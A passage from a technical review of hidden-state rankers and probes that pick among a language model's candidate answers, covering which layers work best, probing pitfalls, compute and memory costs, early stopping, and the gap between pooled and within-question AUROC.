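Larger models also change most clearly near the end. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families. At each layer, they trained a map to recover the model's final next-token prediction, then tracked which directions in the hidden state the map relied on. These directions shifted over roughly the first 20% of the layers, stayed fairly stable for the next 59%, and shifted again over the last 21%. In that last stage, the layers' additions to the hidden state became up to ten times larger and lined up with the directions the output matrix uses.

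The last stage took up nearly the same number of layers in the Qwen models, however deep the model was. If this stage makes probes worse, the layers to avoid are a fixed number at the end rather than a fixed fraction of the model, and a depth of 0.6 comes before them on average. Lombardo and colleagues did not test whether the last stage makes probes worse. They measured only information about the next token, and they did not intervene on the models to establish what each stage does.

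The change is sharper in some models than in others. In *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), the probability of the next word jumped between the last two hidden states of GPT-2 but rose gradually across the layers of Pythia. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) found a fairly clear middle stage in Qwen models and a broader, more irregular pattern in Gemma 3. A drop at the last layer in one model family is therefore weak evidence of a similar drop in another.

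Some information that is rarely needed to predict the next token is also still present in the final layers. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen3-4B to predict how many tokens remained in its answers to GSM8K problems. The average error fell through the middle of the network and levelled off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. Information about correctness could persist in the same way.

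### The end of an answer

The last token of an answer is an extreme case. If the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.999, the training loss at that position is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001. Other information about the answer can barely reduce that loss.

This creates no pressure to keep information about correctness in the last layer, but it doesn't require removing that information either. Llama-3.1-8B's output matrix converts the last layer's vector of 4,096 numbers into scores for about 128,000 tokens, so almost any change in the vector changes some scores. Changes in the scores of very improbable tokens hardly affect the loss, so the vector can also carry other information, which may be why HSRM still did well with the last layer.

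The argument also has a gap at the last token of an answer. Middle layers are supposed to hold more information because the model uses it at later tokens, but here there may be no later tokens. Any sign of correctness at this position is probably a by-product of something else, such as computing whether to stop or check the work again. Next-token specialization can explain why the last layer would lose this signal, but not why the signal exists.

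No group that built a ranker has tested this case by comparing layers at positions where the next token is nearly fixed with layers at positions where it is open. The closest result is from *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), which found that probes for detecting false answers generally did better at the end of the first sentence than at the last generated token. However, the paper attributes this to rambling and repetition at the end of the text, not to a predictable end marker.

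### Evidence from text embeddings

The broadest evidence for middle layers comes from tasks that use a hidden state as an embedding, a vector that represents a whole text. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several kinds of model:

- Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token
- BERT, which fills in missing words and can attend in both directions
- LLM2Vec, a version of Llama 3 adapted to produce embeddings
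- Mamba, which processes text with a running state instead of attention

The evaluation covered 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark: ten on classification, nine on sentence similarity, six on clustering, four on reranking and three on matching pairs of texts. On nearly every task, at least one intermediate layer outperformed the last layer. The average improvement was between 2 and 16 points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

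The size of the improvement is better evidence than how often it occurs. If 24 layers were equally good and differed only by chance, the last layer would still score below some other layer on 23 of every 24 tasks. Chance and picking the best layer by its test score could explain part of a 2-point gap, but they are unlikely to explain a 16-point gap averaged over many tasks.

Skean and colleagues used seven measures to describe what changes between layers. The main one, prompt entropy, measures how widely the hidden states of a text's tokens spread out. It starts from a table of the dot products between every pair of token vectors. The eigenvalues of this table give the amount of spread along each of several perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives shares p_i, and the entropy is

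S_α = log(Σ p_i^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, the value they typically use, the entropy becomes −Σ p_i log p_i. For a text of two tokens with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the shares are 0.5 and 0.5, so the entropy is 0.69. With vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Two identical vectors have an entropy of 0.

Curvature measures how sharply the path turns as it goes from one token's vector to the next. If three tokens have vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the path is straight and the curvature is 0. If the third vector is (1, 1) instead, the path turns by 90 degrees.

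The remaining type of measure tests for invariance to small changes in the input. Skean and colleagues made two damaged copies of each text by splitting words, altering characters and simulating typing errors. One measure, InfoNCE, checks whether a copy's vector is closer to its partner's vector than to those of copies of other texts. Suppose there are two texts, and a copy has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 with a copy of the other text. In the simplest form of the measure, the loss is ln(1 + e^(0.1 − 0.9)), or 0.37. If the two similarities are equal, the loss is 0.69, which is no better than guessing.

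In Pythia, entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers, especially in larger models. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba's curves were flatter. Across the layers of Pythia-410M, all the measures were strongly related to task scores. Skean and colleagues conclude that middle layers balance discarding noise with keeping information useful for tasks.

### Why this evidence is indirect

The embedding tasks do not test whether an answer is correct. Even the reranking tasks mostly test relevance, such as whether two questions on a help forum are duplicates. Two solutions that differ in a single digit have almost the same topic and wording, so a good embedding for these tasks should place them close together, but a ranker needs to separate them. Good embeddings tend to be invariant to small changes in the text, and this invariance might make a layer worse for ranking.

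The link with entropy is also only a correlation across layers. Many properties rise and fall smoothly with depth, so two of them can be strongly correlated without one causing the other. The best predictors of task scores also differed between models. They included curvature and InfoNCE in Pythia, but two other measures ranked highest in BERT.

Another study links the middle layers' advantage to a peak in intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the vectors for different texts vary. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) used hidden states from OPT and Pythia models to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. The best layer for this was at 40 to 70% depth, although the last layer was always best at predicting the next token. Layers that predicted brain activity well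 tended to have a high intrinsic dimension. This can coexist with low prompt entropy, because prompt entropy concerns the tokens within one text. The same advantage can therefore be described as either compression or richness.

Skean and colleagues attribute the mid-network dip to next-token training, partly because of a comparison with image models. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, but rose toward the last layer in four image models trained in other ways. But in their own results, BERT's middle layers also beat its last one, and BERT is not trained to predict the next token. In *Elucidating the Role of Feature Normalization in IJEPA* (2025), an image encoder that does not predict patches in sequence also did markedly worse at its last layer than at layers just below it. Specialization for whatever task a model is trained on fits these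 results better than specialization for next-token prediction.

*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) suggests that looking for one best layer may be a mistake. Its method uses labelled examples to select several layers. It first picks the layer from which a linear probe predicts the labels best, with an adjustment for how evenly the layer's values spread across directions. It then removes from every other layer what the chosen layer already accounts for, and picks the one that best explains the remaining error. Together, the selected layers beat standard methods on a range of text and image tasks, with larger gains in deeper models. This fits the small gains that Li and Zhu got from joining four layers, although Batra and colleagues did not rank a model's own answers.

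### Present information and readable information

In principle, the last layer's hidden state at the last token usually identifies the entire text, including every mistake in it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about initialization and training, two different texts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. The paper also compares about 5 billion pairs of texts and finds no pair with the same state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two states was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last layer.

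A hidden state can contain the information needed to find a mistake even if a small probe can't extract it. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 if a solution doubles some quantity, another is 1 if the question requires doubling, and the solution is right exactly when the two numbers match. A linear probe on these two numbers can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. If the next layer computes whether they match and stores the result as a third number, a linear probe can read correctness from that number alone, even though the layer added no new information.

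Lombardo and colleagues found the same difference in real models. In the middle stage, their trained map recovered the model's final prediction at about 56% of positions, while the model's own output matrix, applied to the same hidden states, recovered it at only 3 to 10%. The hidden states therefore often contained the prediction already, in a form that the output matrix usually failed to decode.

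A model computes each layer from the one below, so the complete set of states in a later layer can't hold more information about the input than the complete set in an earlier one. But a single vector can hold more than the vector at the same position in an earlier layer, because attention gathers information from other positions. Before the first layer, the vector at the last position represents only the last token. By the middle of the network, it can combine a quantity from the question with a result from the solution. A ranker that reads one vector can therefore improve with depth at first, as the model gathers and compares information, and get worse later if the last layers put the result in a form that is harder for the ranker to use.

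### How the last layer can look worse than it is

The way researchers extract and process hidden states can also put the last layer at a disadvantage. Transformers usually normalize the last layer's output, rescaling the vector before multiplying it by the output matrix. *Refit the Probe* (2026) notes that a common software option returns Pythia's last state after this normalization but the other states before it. A layer sweep that uses this option compares a normalized vector with unnormalized ones. The effect can be small. Shai and colleagues got a regression error of 0.0004 before normalization and 0.0003 after it.

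The scale of the hidden states also matters, because most probes penalize large weights to prevent overfitting. In ridge regression, which Batra and colleagues use, the penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights. For a single feature whose squared values add up to S, the penalty multiplies the weight from unpenalized regression by S / (S + λ). With S = 100 and λ = 100, this halves the weight. If the feature's values are ten times larger, S is 10,000 and the penalty reduces the weight by only about 1%. Using the same λ for every layer therefore shrinks a probe's weights more where the values are small than where they are large, as they often are near the end of a network.

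A badly chosen penalty can ruin a result. In *Refit the Probe*, an overly strong penalty cut a layer's accuracy from 0.978 to 0.418. But some patterns persist when the penalty changes. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a jump in accuracy between two layers stayed close to 0.3 as the penalty varied by a factor of 10,000.

Standardizing each dimension to the same average and spread in every layer removes much of the problem. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that this changes how easily training finds the boundary between two classes, but not whether a linear probe can separate them. Overall vector length is probably not the main cause. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), probes did about as well after every vector was rescaled to length 1, and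 length alone predicted almost nothing. Differences in scale between the dimensions of one vector remain a possible cause.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Extending the comparison of linear and nonlinear rankers suggested earlier could test most of these explanations. Researchers would record the hidden states at every layer, including the last layer both before and after normalization. They would train a linear probe and a small nonlinear network on each layer, first with raw values and one shared penalty, then with standardized values and a separately tuned penalty. They would compare the versions by within-question AUROC on new questions.

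To test next-token specialization, researchers could add a short question after each answer, such as "Is this answer correct?", and record the hidden states just before the model replies. The next token would then depend on whether the answer is correct, whereas without the question it is almost certainly an end marker. Any added text gives the model more computation, so a control version would need a question of similar length with an obvious reply, such as "Is this answer in English?"

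| Explanation for the last layer's disadvantage | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Scaling or a poorly chosen penalty | The gap closes with standardized values and tuned penalties |
| Correctness is present but harder to read | The gap remains for the linear probe but closes for the nonlinear network |
| Correctness is too faint for any small scorer | The gap remains for both |
| The last layer is specialized for the next token | The gap shrinks after the question about correctness but not after the control question |

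More than one explanation could be true. The added question would also change the middle layers, so the important result is whether the last layer improves more than they do. A stricter test would be to train models with separate storage and prediction stacks, as Kim did, and probe both stacks for correctness. Those models would need to be much larger than Kim's to produce enough correct solutions to hard problems.

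## What the ranker costs and what it saves

The ranker saves computation mainly by avoiding the need to run a reward model. The choice of layer can affect the ranker's accuracy, but it hardly changes the amount of computation. The generator has to run all of its layers to produce each token, so it has already computed the hidden states at every depth by the end of an answer. Taking vectors from layer 19 of 32 instead of the last layer therefore saves no computation on those tokens. Some designs need one extra position at the end of an answer, where the generator could stop at layer 19, but that saves less than half of one token's computation.

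### Arithmetic for a 500-token answer

A transformer uses nearly every weight once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes about two operations per parameter. A reward model with 8 billion parameters therefore performs about 2 × 8 billion × 500, or 8 trillion, operations to process a 500-token answer. This estimate leaves out the comparisons between positions in attention, which add only about 1% at this length.

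The pointwise version of Language Ranker applies its 294,912 weights to one vector per candidate, which takes about 590,000 operations each time. It also processes the instruction's vector once per question, which takes the same number of operations. Ranking ten candidates therefore takes 6.5 million operations, compared with 80 trillion for the reward model.

A ranker's parameter count is a poor guide to how much compute it uses, because some designs apply their weights to many more vectors than others. The table's figure for HSRM assumes a solution with ten steps.

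| Scorer | Input for one candidate | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 500 tokens | 8 trillion |
| Reward model built from GPT-2 | 500 tokens | 0.1 trillion |
| SWIFT | 33 vectors for each of 500 tokens | 270 million |
| HSRM | 10 vectors | 42 million |
| Language Ranker, pointwise | 1 vector | 0.6 million |

SWIFT has slightly fewer weights than Language Ranker but needs over 400 times as many operations. Both are still negligible next to an 8-billion-parameter model.

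Li and Zhu estimate that HSRM has about 3,500 times fewer parameters than a 7-billion-parameter process reward model and needs about five orders of magnitude fewer operations per candidate. The method used in the table gives a similar ratio of operations, about 180,000 to 1. These figures come from counting operations, so they don't show how much faster a complete system would run.

### The saving as a share of the total

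Writing a 500-token answer with an 8-billion-parameter generator also takes about 8 trillion operations. With a reward model of the same size, the system does 16 trillion operations per candidate, so replacing the reward model with a ranker removes half of them. The ranker adds too few operations to change this fraction.

More generally, if the generator has G parameters and the reward model has R, replacing the reward model saves R / (G + R) of the arithmetic. The saving exceeds half when the reward model is larger than the generator. Li and Zhu compared HSRM with a 7.6-billion-parameter process reward model on answers from Qwen3 generators. With the smallest generator, which has 1.7 billion parameters, the saving would be about 82%. Replacing a GPT-2 reward model used with an 8-billion-parameter generator would save less than 2%. The formula assumes that the reward model processes each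 answer once. A verifier that processes each candidate many times, like the one from Kwok and colleagues, requires more arithmetic, so replacing it would save more.

The saving in time is usually smaller than the saving in arithmetic. A generator writes one token at a time, and the processor has to read all the weights from memory for each one. A reward model receives the whole answer at once, so the processor can handle all 500 tokens in parallel and read the weights only once.

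Suppose a processor reads 2 trillion bytes per second and performs 150 trillion operations per second. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight occupies 16 billion bytes, so each reading of the weights takes 8 milliseconds. Writing 500 tokens one at a time requires 500 readings, which take at least 4 seconds, while the arithmetic for scoring those tokens takes 0.05 seconds. Candidates written together share each reading, so adding another takes little extra time until the arithmetic becomes slower than the reading.

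| Candidates written together | Writing time (seconds) | Scoring time (seconds) | Time saved by removing the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.05 | 1% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 100 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 50% |

The example ignores overhead, but it shows why the same ranker can save much more on a busy server than on a personal computer answering one question. Removing the reward model also frees memory. Li and Zhu put HSRM's weights at 4 to 7 MB, compared with about 15 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model. Without a ranker, a system must hold both large models in the processor's memory or keep swapping them in and out.

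### Measured scoring times

Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues timed a ranker called LiLaVe against a text-based reward model in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (2025). LiLaVe uses a collection of small decision trees to score 80 hidden states from the end of each answer, then averages the scores. It scored 1,319 answers to GSM8K problems in about 3.4 seconds on a laptop CPU. The reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, took nearly 20 minutes on a GH200, a powerful data-center GPU, so LiLaVe was about 350 times faster.

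The comparison excludes the time spent generating the answers and extracting their hidden states. Piotrowski and colleagues acknowledge that, with generation included, the speedup is at most about two times when the verifier is the same size as the generator. The reward model also seems to have run very inefficiently. It took about 0.9 seconds per answer, but such a GPU should need only a small fraction of that time to do the arithmetic for a few hundred tokens.

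Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) provide a more informative comparison in *ReProbe* because they timed several reward models. ReProbe is a transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters that scores each reasoning step from the generator's internal activations. The timings cover scoring 500 MATH solutions one at a time and again exclude generation.

| Scorer | Parameters | Time for 500 solutions |
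|---|---|---|
| ReProbe | Under 10 million | 13 to 14 seconds |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 17 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 7 billion | 34 seconds |
| Universal-PRM-Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7 billion | 4 minutes 22 seconds |
| H4-Qwen2.5-PRM-1.5B-0.2 | 1.5 billion | 8 minutes 20 seconds |

ReProbe was the fastest, but only about 2.6 times as fast as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. At this scale, fixed overheads such as moving data and starting each computation probably take much longer than the probe's arithmetic. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models differed in speed by a factor of 29, which Ni and colleagues attribute to the models' software. A large measured speedup may therefore come from a slow baseline. A fair test would time the whole process, from question to chosen answer, with equally well-optimized code.

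### Training and the answers it requires

Training a ranker is quick once the hidden states are available. Zhang and colleagues report these times for the MBPP programming task, including the time to load data:

| Scorer | Ordinary processor (CPU) | A100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Language Ranker, listwise | 67 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Language Ranker, pointwise | 71 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Reward model built from GPT-2 | More than 1 hour | 72 seconds |
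| Reward model built from Llama-3.1-8B | Too slow to report | 24 minutes |

On the same GPU, the listwise ranker trained about 33 times faster than the large reward model but less than twice as fast as the GPT-2 reward model. Its greater advantage over the GPT-2 model is that it doesn't need a GPU. LiLaVe took 15 minutes to train on a CPU. ReProbe, which processes the states of every token, took about four hours on a GH200.

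None of these times includes generating the training answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled 37,400 of these answers for MBPP. Even if the programs averaged only 100 tokens, the processor in the earlier example would need about seven minutes to generate them, about six times the 67 seconds it took to train the ranker.

The computation spent generating training answers doesn't affect the comparison with a reward model trained on the same answers, because both need them. It matters when the alternative is to download an existing reward model and use it unchanged. Generating a training answer takes about as much arithmetic as scoring one answer of the same length with a reward model the size of the generator. A ranker therefore has to score about as many candidates as it had training answers before it saves computation overall.

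| Ranker | Training answers for one task and generator | Questions needed to break even, with ten candidates each |
|---|---|---|
| LiLaVe | 5,000 | 500 |
| SWIFT | 48,000 | 4,800 |
| Language Ranker on MATH | 100,000 | 10,000 |

A service with many users would reach these numbers quickly, but a small evaluation might not. When Guo and colleagues tested SWIFT on 500 questions with 64 candidates each, it scored 32,000 answers, fewer than it had needed for training.

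Training on fewer answers takes less compute but reduces accuracy. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, increasing HSRM's training set from 25 to 500 problems raised best-of-8 accuracy from 83.4% to 86.2% and within-question AUROC from 0.61 to 0.72. At 64 answers per problem, the larger set required generating 32,000 answers instead of 1,600.

Labels can also be expensive when a program can't assign them. ReProbe needs a label for every step, so Ni and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, annotate about 32,000 solutions. They put the cost at about $200 per generator in two places in the paper and at more than $2,000 in another. In a cheaper version, the generator labelled its own steps after seeing the reference answer. The probe trained on those labels detected errors about as well on average, so paying for a stronger model's labels may be unnecessary.

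The work of building a ranker has to be repeated for each new generator, because a ranker trained on one model's hidden states can't simply run on another's. Further training of the same generator can also change its hidden states enough that the ranker needs checking and perhaps replacing. A text-based reward model can score any generator's answers without retraining, although its accuracy may vary. Ni and colleagues suggest publishing ready-made probes for widely used models, so that one round of training could serve many users.

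### Memory for the hidden states

A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which take up 8,192 bytes (about 8 KB) at two bytes each. The table gives the storage each design would need for one 500-token answer from a generator with this vector length. The SWIFT figure covers 32 layers plus the embedding, and the HSRM figure is again based on an assumed ten steps.

| Design | Vectors to store | Memory per candidate |
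|---|---|---|
| Language Ranker | 1 | 8 KB |
| HSRM | 10 | 82 KB |
| LiLaVe | 80 | 0.66 MB |
| SWIFT, storing everything | 16,500 | 135 MB |
| SWIFT, keeping running totals | 0 | 8 bytes |

Storing the hidden states SWIFT uses takes about twice as much memory as Llama-3.1-8B's key-value cache. At 500 tokens per answer, the states for 64 candidates take about 8.7 GB, more than half the size of the model's weights. The full training set of 48,000 answers would take about 6.5 TB, which helps explain why SWIFT's code has an option to recompute the states.

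SWIFT's formula makes this storage unnecessary. The score is the sum of each token's gate times its reward, divided by the sum of the gates, so a system only has to keep those two running sums for each candidate. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 1 and −4 and gates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the first sum goes from 0.1 to 0.2 to −3, and the second goes from 0.1 to 0.2 to 1. Dividing them gives −3. The reward and the input to the gate are also sums over layers, so the system can add each layer's contribution as the generator computes it and then discard that layer's vector. This requires running SWIFT inside the generator's software.

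For designs that keep a single vector, the small size makes it practical to run the ranker on another machine. Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the generator on central servers and sending its vectors to rankers on users' own devices. Each ranker could then learn one person's preferences without a separate copy of the generator.

### Access to hidden states

Software for serving language models mainly returns text, sometimes with token probabilities, so collecting hidden states takes extra code and can slow down generation. Piotrowski and colleagues warn that the slowdown may be significant in practice, although they don't measure it. Ni and colleagues built hidden-state extraction into a pipeline based on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and released the code. Their work shows that extraction works with fast serving software, but not how much speed a busy server would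 lose.

Other internal signals can be harder to collect. One version of ReProbe uses attention weights, which measure how strongly each position draws on earlier ones. Fast attention software avoids storing these weights, so collecting them requires slower code. Training this version took about 32 GPU-hours, compared with four for the version that uses hidden states.

Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide hidden states, so their customers can't run rankers that need them, though the companies could. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest the logits-only version of SWIFT (then called ELHSR), which needs only the generator's next-token scores. On MATH with 64 candidates, it was 3.0 to 6.8 points less accurate than the version with hidden states, depending on the generator.

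The logits-only version is less practical for closed models than its small size suggests. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 possible tokens, so the logits for a 500-token answer take up about 128 MB at two bytes each, nearly as much as all the hidden states. Guo and colleagues argue that the scorer is small enough to run on a smartphone, but sending the logits to the phone would be slow. Many interfaces also return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, and this scorer was not trained on that input.

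Another option is to run an open model on the closed model's answers and use the open model's hidden states. Piotrowski and colleagues tested this with two open models, running Llama-3.1-8B on answers from Phi-3.5-mini. On MATH-500, pooled AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.93 when LiLaVe used Phi's own states. On GSM8K, it was 0.83 with either model's states. A large model has to process every answer again, as a reward model would, so this approach loses the ranker's main saving. A ranker that used only layer 19 of 32 could skip the last 13 layers and avoid about 40% of this computation, but LiLaVe can't do this because it also uses the last layer.

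### Dropping weak answers before they are finished

Generation still uses the most compute once the reward model is gone, so the next way to save is to generate fewer tokens. A probe suits this because it can score an unfinished answer with almost no extra compute. Suppose a generator starts 16 answers of 500 tokens each, and a probe scores them all at the halfway point. If the system finishes only the four highest-scoring answers, it generates 16 × 250 + 4 × 250 = 5,000 tokens instead of 8,000, a saving of 37.5%. This risks dropping a correct answer that starts badly.

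Repeated checks take more computation with a reward model. Suppose an answer has ten steps of 50 tokens, and the reward model processes the whole answer so far after each step. It processes 50 + 100 + … + 500 = 2,750 tokens, more than five times the length of the answer. The reward model could avoid the repetition by keeping its earlier computations in memory, but it would still have to process every new token.

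Ni and colleagues used ReProbe to guide a beam search over reasoning steps. The search keeps five partial solutions, samples five possible next steps for each, scores all 25 and keeps the best five. Unlike the halfway check, it does not reduce generation. For a 500-token solution, the generator writes about 12,500 tokens, as many as for 25 complete answers and 2.5 times as many as for best-of-10.

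The extra computation did not always help. With beam search, Qwen3-8B scored 90.7% to 96.7% on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, depending on the version of ReProbe, compared with 86.8% for a single ordinary attempt. On MATH, it scored 81.8% to 90.3%, below the 92.4% Ni and colleagues list for a single attempt. They used random subsets of the test questions, so the figures may not be exactly comparable. Still, pruning partial solutions can apparently remove good ones.

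ReProbe was also tested as a way to decide when to consult a process reward model. Only steps that ReProbe marked as uncertain went to the larger model. On MATH, this skipped about 56% of the reward model's evaluations and detected wrong steps as well as the reward model did alone. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate proofs, it skipped 31% with a stricter threshold, which was needed because the MATH threshold made detection clearly worse.

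The reward model has to process the first six steps of a solution to score the seventh, so skipping 56% of the evaluations doesn't save 56% of its computation. The system saves computation only on the steps after the last uncertain one, or on whole solutions with no uncertain steps.

### Sampling more only when needed

LiLaVe can also reduce the number of answers the generator starts. In Piotrowski and colleagues' conditional majority voting, the generator first writes one answer using its most probable tokens. If LiLaVe's score for it is above a threshold, the system returns it. Otherwise, the generator samples n more answers and the system takes a majority vote. If a share f of first answers score below the threshold, the average number of answers per question is 1 + f × n. With f = 0.3 and n = 16, this is 5.8, compared with 16 for voting on every question.

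On the two datasets with reported results, this method was more accurate than ordinary voting with the same total number of samples, especially when that number was small. The best threshold and number of extra samples varied, so a user would have to tune both on separate validation questions.

The same score can determine when to ask the generator to correct its answer. Asking for a correction every time lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 points, because the generator often replaced right answers with wrong ones. Asking only after a low score gave significant gains on two of four datasets and smaller ones on the rest. It also took less compute, since most high-scoring answers needed no second attempt.

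Deciding whether to sample more is easier than choosing among candidates. The threshold applies across questions, so a probe can help just by identifying hard questions, even if it can't distinguish between two answers to the same question. Pooled AUROC is therefore a suitable measure here. Piotrowski and colleagues found that LiLaVe predicted correctness better than chance even from the first few tokens. Those early hidden states can contain little about the solution, so they probably reflect the question's difficulty, which could still help a system decide which questions need more samples.

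### Stopping once an answer looks right

Probes can also save computation in models that reason at length before answering, because these models often keep checking after they have reached a correct answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the group that built Language Ranker) trained a probe to decide when to stop. They divided each reasoning trace into chunks that ended in an intermediate answer, using words such as "wait" and "alternatively" to find where the model changed course. The probe used the last layer's hidden state at the end of each chunk to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. They accepted the first answer whose probability exceeded a threshold.

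With R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the results were:

| Stopping rule | Accuracy (%) | Reduction in generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 88.6 | None |
| Stop at a probability of 0.90 | 88.6 | 19% |
| Stop at a probability of 0.85 | 88.2 | 24% |

The loss of 0.4 points at the lower threshold is about two questions out of 500. Stopping every trace after a fixed number of intermediate answers scored about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe with a threshold of 0.8 at a similar number of tokens.

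These savings come from a simulation on reasoning traces the model had already finished. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash find the intermediate answers, and they merged chunks without an answer into a neighboring chunk that had one. A live system would have to recognize an intermediate answer without seeing the text that follows, and calling another large model to do so would offset some of the savings.

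The probe might be usable before the model reaches an answer. In another experiment, it was 79% accurate at the end of a chunk and about 10 points less accurate halfway through. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* does not test stopping at these earlier points, where errors would be more common. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) instead has the model judge whether its reasoning is sufficient, which would also work without access to hidden states.

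## Control tests of what the ranker detects

A ranker that predicts correctness well may be detecting something easier to detect than correctness. Correct answers are more common on easy questions, and they are more often popular, complete and well formatted. A probe trained on right and wrong labels will use any of these cues that lowers its training error, but some of them, such as question difficulty, are useless for choosing among answers to the same question.

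Suppose a probe scores ten answers to each of two questions. It gives every answer to question A a score of 0.9, and nine of them are correct. It gives every answer to question B a score of 0.1, and one of them is correct. As in the similar example from Zhou and colleagues, pooled AUROC is 0.90 and within-question AUROC is 0.5. The scores are also perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the answers scored 0.9 and 10% of those scored 0.1 are correct. But the answers to each question all tie, so the system has to pick one at random.

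Only 18 of the 100 pairs behind the pooled figure compare answers to the same question, nine for A and nine for B. Tiny changes to the scores can break the ties in either direction:

| Order within each question | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers tied | 0.90 | 0.5 | 50% on average |
| Correct answers slightly higher | 0.99 | 1.0 | 100% |
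| Correct answers slightly lower | 0.81 | 0.0 | 0% |

Here, a ranker that always returns a wrong answer has a pooled AUROC of 0.81, which would normally look like a good result.

### A well-calibrated probe that ranks weakly

The probes that Xi and colleagues trained on factual questions come close to this example. They tested the probes on four datasets, each with 1,000 questions and ten answers per question. For Qwen3-14B on EntityQuestions, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 52.9 for the confidence the model stated in words. Pooled AUROC was 0.913.

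Within-question AUROC was much lower, at 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. It was below pooled AUROC on every dataset, by 0.07 to 0.24. With 32 candidates per question, returning the one with the highest probe score was about as accurate as majority voting and far below oracle accuracy. Xi and colleagues cite a similar result from *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025), which found that internal states only weakly identify the correct response among a model's own samples.

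Within a question, the probe ranked answers no better than voting, which counts how many candidates gave the same answer. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It proposes that directions in the hidden states track how much probability the model gives an answer, which can differ between two equally correct answers. A probe that detects this probability would estimate from one candidate what voting measures from many. That would save computation when the system has sampled only one answer, but add little once it has sampled 32.

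Another experiment suggests that differences in the probe's scores between answers to the same question carry little useful information. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to state the probe's scores as its own confidence. They then replaced each answer's score with the average over 20 answers to the same question, which removed all the information a ranker could use. On datasets outside the training data, this reduced the calibration error of the stated confidence from 0.113 to 0.099.

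### How much better HSRM ranks

Li and Zhu report a within-question AUROC of 0.71 to 0.72 for HSRM on GSM8K, which looks clearly better than 0.65. But those figures come from the smallest generator, Qwen3-1.7B. In a separate experiment with all four generators, the same ranker scored lower:

| Generator | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.670 | 0.597 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.638 | 0.560 |
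| Qwen3-8B | 0.682 | 0.577 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.649 | 0.537 |

The factual probes' scores of 0.637 and 0.650 are close to HSRM's range on GSM8K and above all of its scores on MATH-500. For Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the default ranker's scores differ by almost 0.05 between experiments, more than the variation between training runs explains. A gap of 0.07 between two papers that use different models and questions is therefore weak evidence that one ranker is better.

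The training loss could explain part of any real gap. The factual probes learned from pooled labels, and training HSRM that way instead of with its usual pairwise loss lowered its within-question AUROC by about 0.03.

The task could also matter. A wrong solution to a word problem often contains a visible mistake, whereas the only sign of a wrong name in reply to a trivia question may be that the model recalled it less firmly. But HSRM's low scores on MATH-500 show that written-out steps don't guarantee good ranking.

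The best-supported explanation is token position, at least for generators that think before answering. The factual probes used the hidden state just before the final answer, which could not reflect the answer's tokens. HSRM uses an input that includes the last token, and it ranked MATH-500 answers better when it used only the text after the thinking. Within-question AUROC then reached 0.74 with Qwen3-1.7B and 0.88 with Qwen3-4B.

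The within-question AUROC of 0.88 probably rests on few questions. The accuracies and their spreads match three training runs tested on 100 questions, and the metric leaves out every question whose eight candidates are all right or all wrong. Those may be most of the questions for a generator as accurate as the 4B model, whose accuracy rose only from 86.3% to 87.0%. If 15 questions remained and their individual AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the average would be about 0.06. The reported uncertainty of 0.023 covers only differences between training runs. The evidence supports reading the text after the thinking, but a typical score for such a ranker could be well below 0.88.

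### Length, formatting and unfinished answers

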